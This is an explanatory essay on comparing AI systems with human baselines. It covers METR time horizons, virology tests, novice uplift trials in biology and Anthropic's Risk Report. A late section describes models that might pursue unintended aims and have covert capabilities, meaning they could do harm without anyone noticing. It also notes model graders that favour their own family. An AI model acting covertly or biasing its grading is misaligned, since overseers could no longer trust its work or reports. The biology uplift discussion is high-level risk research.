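METR checked how accurate the times are by looking at tasks that several people had completed and tasks with both an estimate and a measured time. It concluded that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. So a task that an expert estimates at 16 hours could easily be a 4-hour task.

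Random errors of this size don't cancel out at the top of the scale. If 20 tasks all take exactly eight hours and their estimates scatter around eight, the tasks recorded at 16 hours or more are there only because somebody overestimated them, and a model that completes them gets too much credit. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, observing how the horizons changed, and projecting the trend back to zero noise. The correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR couldn't rule out reductions as small as zero or as large as 60%.

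METR's exclusion of failed attempts has the opposite effect. If somebody gives up on a task after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours. Leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it was, and so makes the models' horizons look shorter too. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, in which case the time they spent is little evidence of how long the task takes.

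The two corrections would nearly offset each other. If they were independent, applying both would move a 12-hour horizon to between 9 and 13 hours. This suggests that the bias is small, but it doesn't narrow the confidence interval.

### Where the two curves cross

Dropping failed attempts also affects the comparison between people and models. The length of a 12-hour task is based only on people who completed it, so a reader who learns that a model completes half of all such tasks may wrongly assume that a person would complete all of them. In the original study, people also failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit, only a generous token limit. If the hired experts were scored pass-or-fail like the models, they would also have a 50% horizon, and it could be far shorter than the longest tasks.

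An alternative is to draw a success curve for people as well and find the task length at which it crosses the model's. The model is more likely than a hired expert to succeed at tasks shorter than that, and less likely at longer ones. This measures people and the model in the same way, so people no longer get a perfect score by definition.

Suppose that experts succeed on half of all 90-minute tasks and that their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer (β = 0.5). A model succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks, but its success rate falls faster (β = 0.8). Under the logistic formula, the two curves cross at about 20.5 hours, where both succeed only about 21% of the time. The model succeeds more often than the experts on all shorter tasks.

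If higher pay persuades the experts to give up less often, so that they succeed on half of all three-hour tasks, the crossing point falls to 6.5 hours. Doubling the experts' horizon has cut the model's apparent lead to less than a third of what it was, although the model is the same. The measure therefore depends heavily on how much the hired experts wanted to finish. In a real job, an employee who is stuck after eight hours usually comes back the next morning.

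The crossing point is also unstable when the two curves are almost parallel. If the model's β in the first example were 0.55 instead of 0.8, the curves would cross at a task length of more than eight years. One LessWrong post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years. METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, so such a number can only come from extending a curve far beyond the data. A more modest use of the human curve would be to compare human and model success rates at task lengths both have attempted, such as one, four and eight hours, and to report how long people had and what they were paid.

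### Hours and difficulty

Human time is a useful measure of difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks, but not of tasks in some other areas. METR found little relation between human time and model success in understanding videos. OpenAI found no relation between its models' success on freelance programming jobs and the jobs' prices, which should reflect the hours the work takes.

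Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time within METR's own task set. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily again. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. This mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 with its 4 minutes. The current leaders are well above that range, but nobody knows whether there are similar flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours.

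In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection, that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. Time horizons share this problem with percentiles. They measure hours of human work, so they can grow exponentially whether or not ability does. The objection is correct, but it is less serious for the time horizon than for most benchmark scores, because an employer would pay 12 hours' wages for a 12-hour task, however much ability it requires.

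### Why the trend is sturdier than any one value

Most of the errors described so far multiply all the horizons by roughly the same factor. If METR had hired people who were half as fast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have been 100 minutes instead of 50, and Opus 4.6's would have been 24 hours instead of 12. Opus 4.6's horizon would still be 14.4 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The time it takes for horizons to double depends only on such ratios. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

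Even an error that grows with task length has little effect on the estimated doubling time if the tasks cover a wide enough range of lengths. METR's tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, and METR puts the range of lengths in the original study at a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the study overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two compared with the shortest. The true range would then be a factor of 5,000, or 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of seven months should have been about 7.6 months.

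Nguyen and Fithian's work supports the trend in another way. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. These abilities are almost identical to METR's horizons when plotted against release dates and rescaled to fit the same chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. METR's method doesn't assume that trend, because it doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons.

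The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend because it is based on fewer doublings. Horizons rose from 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out about a year later. That is 3.8 doublings, or roughly one every three months. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the acceleration. If those lengths were overestimated by a factor of two, there would have been 2.8 doublings, or about one every four months. But the errors would have to be very large to explain all of the acceleration. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 2.7 hours, so its measured horizon would have to be more than four times too high. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the old trend.

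ErnestScribbler points to one possible error that could change the doubling time and that outsiders can't check without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Horizons may not be growing as fast in ordinary work as on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Part of the 33-fold gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates new models'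 horizons from their scores on a different index, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest a gap. The slower growth is harder to interpret, because employees probably give models harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve. That would hold down the measured horizon even if the models were getting better at every kind of task.

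## Expert scores and novice trials in judging biological risk

People also compare machines with experts to judge danger, especially in biology, where knowledge that helps a researcher develop a vaccine could help someone else make a weapon. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The experts and the model only answered questions, so the result doesn't show that anyone with a chatbot could do a virologist's work.

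### The Virology Capabilities Test

The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025. They cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on part of the test. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick all the true ones.

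According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The doctors in Microsoft's study, by contrast, couldn't look anything up. The biology experts answered only questions that matched their own expertise and averaged about 22%, while o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44%.

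Both scores look low partly because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, the virologist will get all six right only about 22% of the time. A model that judges each one correctly 87% of the time will get all six right about 43% of the time. The model therefore scores about twice as high as the virologist, although it is only nine percentage points more accurate on each statement.

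The 94% figure is more informative than most claims about "PhD-level" AI. Each virologist was compared with the model individually, unlike GPQA's panel of experts, and only on questions in the virologist's own specialty. This choice of questions favored the experts, who would presumably have done worse on the full set, but the model still outscored nearly all of them. The experts had to work alone, so the figure doesn't show how a laboratory team would have done.

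Later scores can add little to this result, since o3 had already outscored 94% of the experts. They can also be hard to compare with the original scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images, and warns against reading the result as a score on the full test. Comparing it with the experts' 22% would mean comparing scores on different sets of questions. Leaving out the images would also favor the model if models are still weaker at vision than at text.

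Some developers are now writing tests closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. However, the agent only interprets the data and does not carry out the experiment.

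### What a correct answer leaves undone

Getting a laboratory result takes equipment, materials, steady hands and enough time to repeat what fails. It also requires asking the right question. The expert who wrote each VCT question had already decided which details mattered, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to mention.

A beginner may not recognize a bad answer either. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions and a model has a 95% chance of giving good advice on each. Someone who follows all the advice has only about a 36% chance of getting every decision right. An expert who corrects four out of five mistakes has a 99% chance of getting each decision right, and about an 82% chance of getting all 20 right. The model is therefore much more dependable when an expert uses it, and its VCT score doesn't measure how much it would help a novice.

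Uplift trials directly measure how much an AI system helps people. Researchers give some people the system and others only the usual resources, then compare what the two groups achieve, much as they do in trials of AI and office productivity.

### Novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues ran an uplift trial on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. People in the AI condition could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models, while those working without AI could search the web.

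Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, which slightly overstates the gain, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The gap between the odds ratio and the accuracy ratio grows when success is common. If people without AI had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would have meant 81% accuracy with AI, only 1.6 times as high.

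On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with the experts' average of 22.2%. The experts didn't have AI, and the comparison involves a small number of people, but it is still striking that people with no scientific background could outscore virologists on virology questions.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices who used them scored 25.3%. Adding a person can evidently lower a score as well as raise it, so a test of the model alone may overstate what its users achieve.

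AI didn't help people on a long virology design task for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the AI's usual advantage came from finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

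Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering a historical barrier to biological weapons, which they describe as expertise and "tacit technical knowledge", the practical know-how that people learn by doing. Their results support the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the trial handled a sample. They call the effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question.

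### Novices in a laboratory

The research group Active Site had run a trial on that question in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies had included at most ten people or covered only short tasks. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

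Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

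The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: correct answers | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds × 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Success rate × 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues: a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | Success rate × 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

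Other results looked better for AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues looked at many outcomes, so one of them could reach significance by chance.

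By the end of the trial, participants who had the AI rated its help lower than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

### What the null result excludes

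Researchers found no statistically significant difference in the success rate on the core tasks, but the confidence interval is wide enough that AI could have cut that rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. This null result therefore doesn't prove that AI made no difference.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped people complete the core tasks, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing them, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

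The trial gives much stronger evidence about how many novices succeed at all than about how much AI helps. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. That 2.25-fold increase is inside the interval, so the trial can't rule it out. But at a 27% success rate, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded. Only four did, which would be extremely unlikely if the predicted rate were right. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for novices, but they may have been right about how much AI helps.

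Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement with AI on a typical task and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They conclude that an improvement of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely. This is reasonable, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the result applies to novices using the models of mid-2025.

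### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Some readers took the trial as confirmation that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse, however much a model knows. If so, better models would change little. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, offers a different explanation. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

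In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task. The notebooks provide evidence against concluding from these figures that hands-on work was the main obstacle. Many people had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked.

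Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't finish, 31 had made a choice that could not work. Excluding them, the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen well and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who choose good materials may also be more careful at the bench.

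Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Badly written prompts, which novices tend to write, also worsened the 2025 models' answers more. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, although better advice would still not give anyone practice in handling cells.

Neither trial tested trained biologists, who have less to gain from explanations of the basics but can spot bad advice and already have laboratory skills. A small improvement might matter more for them than a large one for beginners, so a null result with novices doesn't rule out a dangerous effect on more experienced people.

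### From uplift to the chance of an attack

The VCT compares models' scores with specialists' scores, while uplift trials measure how much more people achieve when they have a model. If models outscore specialists on the VCT, a lack of specialist knowledge is probably no longer much of a barrier for somebody who can get good answers out of a model. Neither kind of study gives the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what equipment and materials they can get, and whether somebody stops them.

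Active Site's trial left out several of these obstacles. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies, and they worked on the steps as separate tasks, which made success easier than it would be for somebody starting from nothing. But the eight-week limit made success harder, because a determined person could keep trying for a year.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a larger, fivefold uplift. This would follow, for example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk, because multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. If novices accounted for only a twentieth of the risk, the same uplift would raise the total by just 20%.

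The absolute danger also depends on the starting risk. Doubling a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 adds one expected outbreak every 1,000 years, while doubling 1 in 20 adds one every 20 years. Uplift trials cannot measure that starting probability, and the forecasters' figure for it is a judgment.

Companies can take precautions without knowing that probability. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its own trials in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. When the possible harm is very large, it can make sense to act before a trial has established the effect.

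### When low risk depends on limited ability

Outside biology, too, a judgment of low risk can depend on what a model can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Anthropic judged the risk to be low as of July. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

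Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based this relatively light review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

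When the main reassurance is that a model is not capable enough, underestimating its abilities could make the whole verdict wrong. An underestimate would matter less if the company could show that the model had no harmful aims. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its argument.

When a test compares a machine with people, an employer deciding whether to hand over work is harmed most if the test overstates the machine's ability. Someone judging risk has more reason to worry that the test understates it, perhaps because the people using the machine were inexperienced or it lacked tools it would normally have.

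Tests can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. Drawing also on trends from earlier models and limited information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably still could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

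METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after METR had seen extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

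## What a sound human baseline requires

Most of the well-known comparisons between people and machines have one main fault, and in most cases it favored the machine.

| Comparison | Main fault | Favors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span and context window | No common unit | Machine | Let both consult the same documents and compare their answers |
| Firing rate and clock speed | No common unit | Machine | Time both on one task at a set quality |
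| Synapses and parameters | No common unit, and far more training text | Machine | Teach both from the same material |
| Klarna's 11 and 2 minutes | The chatbot probably got easier inquiries | Machine | Assign inquiries at random |
| GPT-4's bar exam percentile | Many of the candidates were retaking the exam | Machine | Use first-time candidates and blind grading |
| GPQA's expert score | An average of specialists, each in one field | People | Report what individuals score on the whole test |
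| Tests of long documents | Nobody tested any people | People | Test people, with stated time limits |
| Easy questions from Kelly and colleagues | The makers kept questions that people passed and a model failed | People | Test new people, with repeated tries |
| Picture details in the study by Kang and colleagues | People could not zoom in | Machine | Let people zoom |
| Microsoft's medical cases | Doctors had no references or colleagues | Machine | Provide an offline medical library |
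| Mercor's accounting tasks | Twelve people worked alone in unfamiliar files | Machine | Test more people, including some who know the company |
| METR's time horizons | Many lengths are estimates, and failed human attempts don't count | Either | Time more people and draw a success curve for them too |
| Virology questions | Written answers stand in for laboratory work | Machine | Run an uplift trial |

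The first three comparisons need a shared task before anyone can collect a baseline. The other repairs mostly involve choosing whom to test and how. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, provides one checklist for these choices. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

Each item in the standard has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. At a minimum, a developer that uses a human baseline must state how many people took part, their qualifications, scores and time limit, and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how uncertain their scores are, how their test differed from the machine's, and how long they spent on a typical question.

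The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it fully by honestly describing a bad baseline. Companies have usually not done even that much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

### Performance and competence

A test records only performance, but people often use it to draw conclusions about competence, or underlying ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. On this account, the babies understand that things fall but lack the motor control to act on that knowledge.

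A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee among people and taught it American Sign Language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that it lacked the ability to learn a full language.

Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student may pass by cheating, or may know the subject and fail because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that AI researchers ask whether a model's success overstates its competence, but rarely whether its failure understates it.

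Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer: putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. The second approach helped explain why image classifiers had confidently labeled patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the machines more often than they would have by chance.

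The third approach changed the result of a study on cropped pictures. The original researchers used people's responses to choose the crops. People's accuracy at recognizing objects collapsed when the crop shrank past a certain size, while the machines' accuracy fell gradually. When another team used a machine's responses to choose the crops, the machine's accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.

### Who the people are

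Which people to test depends on the conclusion. The representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues recommend suits a claim about people in general, while a claim about automating audits needs auditors. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, advises researchers to name the population they are using. Psychologists have relied too heavily on educated people from rich Western countries, who also wrote a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. A model may therefore resemble the usual volunteers more than it resembles people elsewhere.

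In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend keeping members of the research team out of the sample because they know too much about the test. Kelly and colleagues similarly excluded anyone who had written or reviewed the question.

Some well-known claims had much weaker support. Cowley and colleagues found that one claim that a classifier had beaten people at labeling images rested on a study with a single human annotator. They also found that some of the papers behind claims based on the language benchmark SuperGLUE didn't report how many people took part.

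### The same questions and the same preparation

People and the machine should answer the same questions, with the same answer options. If people can attempt only part of a test, their score should be compared with the machine's score on that part. Ivanova adds that researchers often assume, without checking, that people would do well.

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) reports a study that tested how people respond to misleading and irrelevant instructions. The researchers concluded that their own earlier work had judged models against an oversimplified idea of human behavior. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this error of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human competence.

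Even identical questions can be easier for one side. One question in the Winograd Schema Challenge is what is too small when a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small". By 2020 language models were scoring over 90% on such questions. But they also scored above chance when researchers deleted the first half of the sentence, which should have made the answer impossible to know. They were apparently relying partly on which words tend to occur together. A human baseline would not have exposed this shortcut, so Ivanova recommends adding control questions of this kind and avoiding famous questions that a model may have seen in training.

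How people and models are prepared for a test can affect the comparison as much as the questions do. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples. Millière and Rathkopf report that when another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people had seen.

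Ivanova recommends testing people and models under identical conditions by default, so a model should get no examples if people manage without them. Millière and Rathkopf care more about whether the incidental demands of a task are similarly hard for people and models. These rules can conflict, as in a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and defenders of the models replied that the shuffled version required counting letter positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Allowing the tool makes sense when testing a claim about reasoning by analogy, but poor results without it still count against a claim that models can solve these puzzles unaided.

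### Time, tools and pay

People and machines given the same time limit may still use very different resources. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends recording the number of workers, software licenses, computing time, tokens and human attention. If a system runs for an hour and a person then spends two hours reviewing its output, the total should include those two hours.

A limit on reasoning can also hide a model's ability. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to making a student do a calculation mentally instead of on paper, and point out that the same model can fail a problem with few reasoning steps and solve it with more. The model's token limit therefore belongs in a study's report, next to the human participants' time limit.

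Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead. They see no general answer to this problem.

Many people now use AI in their ordinary work, so it is harder to say what a human score means. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI coding assistant freely. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment about which experiments to run, the 24 experts used Claude Opus 4.8 to write code but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This division was sensible because it kept differences in coding skill from obscuring the judgment that the test was meant to measure.

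Motivation also matters, because the machine will look better if people don't try hard. In tests of dangerous knowledge, this could lead a company to overstate the risk. Yet *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI, found only 47 that mentioned both a base payment and a bonus. *TasteVal* went further than most studies by paying each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. This makes its baseline strong, but the baseline represents well-prepared specialists rather than whoever is available.

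Researchers can also check whether people are paying attention. Kang and colleagues included eight simple checks in their online experiment, and 84 of the 100 participants passed all of them.

### Attempts and scoring

*TasteVal* uses the best of at least two human attempts at each task as its expert baseline. This is a reasonable standard for what a good expert can achieve, but it is higher than a typical expert's score. If two people and an equally able model each try once, and there are no ties, the model has only a one-in-three chance of beating both people. If the people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, the better of two attempts averages about 64.

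Selection can also favor the machine. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the average of three successful builds by the agent. If the agent also had unsuccessful builds, leaving them out makes it look more reliable than it was. The simplest remedy is to give both sides the same number of attempts and combine the results in the same way.

The official answers also need checking. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* reports an experiment in which 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgment. They agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On one benchmark, which asked them to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

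A model that matched every official answer would appear to beat these people by 30 points, even if some of those answers were wrong or some questions had no single right answer. Some of the disagreement may have come from the format, since people moved sliders instead of choosing an option, which is another reason to test people and models in the same format.

Where answers need human graders, the graders should not know who wrote them, as the two lawyers who graded GPT-4's bar exam essays did. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should also report how well graders agreed, for example with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

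κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them by chance alone, so if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

Language models now do much of this grading, and some favor answers from models of the same family. Ivanova therefore recommends grading with a different class of model and comparing its grades with human grades on questions of varying difficulty.

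### How uncertain a small baseline is

Cowley and colleagues ask researchers to report how much people varied, for instance with a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval. The interval for an average runs a certain distance on either side of it:

margin = t × s / √n

In this formula, n is the number of people, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. Suppose 12 people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 12 people, t is 2.20, so the margin is 2.20 × 25 / √12, or about 16 points.

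If these people averaged 37%, as Mercor's 12 accountants did, the interval would run from about 21% to 53%. A model that scored 100% would be far above it. A model that scored 45% would beat the average of these 12 people, but might still be behind such accountants in general. A small baseline can therefore show a large lead, but it can't establish when models first overtook people.

| People tested | Margin with a standard deviation of 25 |
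|---|---|
| 2 | 225 points |
| 12 | 16 points |
| 40 | 8 points |
| 100 | 5 points |

With only two people, the margin of error is wider than the whole scale, because two scores give almost no information about how much people vary. Pooling results from many tasks helps, as long as different people attempt them.

A confidence interval for the group's average doesn't give the range of individual scores, so a claim that a machine beats nearly everybody needs a different calculation. A machine that outscores all 12 experts in a random sample may still be well below the 99th percentile of experts. If it could beat only 78% of them, it would still have about a 5% chance of outscoring all 12 (0.78¹²).

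Recruiting more people does not make up for having too few questions. Testing a thousand accountants on the same four tasks would give a precise score for those tasks but little information about others. The machine's score is also uncertain, since a model can give different answers to the same question. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reporting the number of runs and an uncertainty range for the model's score as well.

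### The date of the test

A company may change a model without changing its name, so Ivanova advises researchers to report when they ran the test. For full credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers must also identify the exact version and the safeguards that were active. If they tested only a version earlier than the one they released, they must estimate how the two differ in capability.

Human scores are usually a steadier reference point than the latest rival model because they change more slowly. This advantage shrinks when the people have AI help. The human scores in *AppSci-Bench* partly reflect the abilities of Claude Opus 4.8, which the two participants used, and the same people might do much better with a newer assistant. Such a baseline needs a date for the people's tools as well as for the machine under test.

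### Equal conditions or realistic ones

Equal conditions and realistic conditions conflict when one side normally relies on something the other does without. Microsoft let neither its doctors nor its models search for information. This was equal, but doctors don't normally work that way. Letting the doctors use references would be more realistic but harder to standardize. One might read for an hour and another might call a colleague, so their scores would vary for reasons the researchers couldn't control, and another team would struggle to repeat the study.

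Equal conditions are better for finding out why scores differ, because they rule out tools and preparation as explanations. They also suit a test that researchers plan to reuse for years. Realistic conditions are better for making a decision, such as whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic system. In that case the system should also have its normal tools, and any doctor who would supervise it should take part in the test. *Between Spark and Silicon* warns against removing ordinary tools from the human-led version of a workflow just to make the AI version look better.

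A study can often test people both with and without reference material. In a study of diagnosis, each doctor could diagnose half the cases unaided and the other half with a fixed offline library. Half of the doctors would use the library first, and the researchers would vary which set of cases each doctor diagnosed with it, so that neither practice nor easier cases favored one condition. The difference between the doctors' scores with and without the library would estimate how much it helped. This design would not measure how much colleagues help, but another team could repeat the test with the same library.

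### What a baseline costs

An invented model report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates the cost of a careful baseline. Its 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $24,000 in total, plus bonuses of up to $200 each for high scores. At the same base rate, halving the margin of error from 16 points to 8 by using 40 people instead of 12 would raise the cost from $19,200 to $64,000.

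Whether a larger human sample is worth the money depends on the size of the gap between the human and machine scores and on the decision the result will inform. Twelve people are enough if the machine leads by 60 points, and the money would be better spent on making the conditions more realistic, but twelve are too few if a company is about to replace a department because of a 10-point lead. Researchers can also save money by giving people a random subset of the questions, as long as they report the machine's score on the same subset.

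### When a test can do without people

Some tests need no human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers leave one out if it would be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, provided they explain why. They can also leave it out if it would be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker models have already scored far above experts. A company choosing between two models for the same job may need only their scores on that job.

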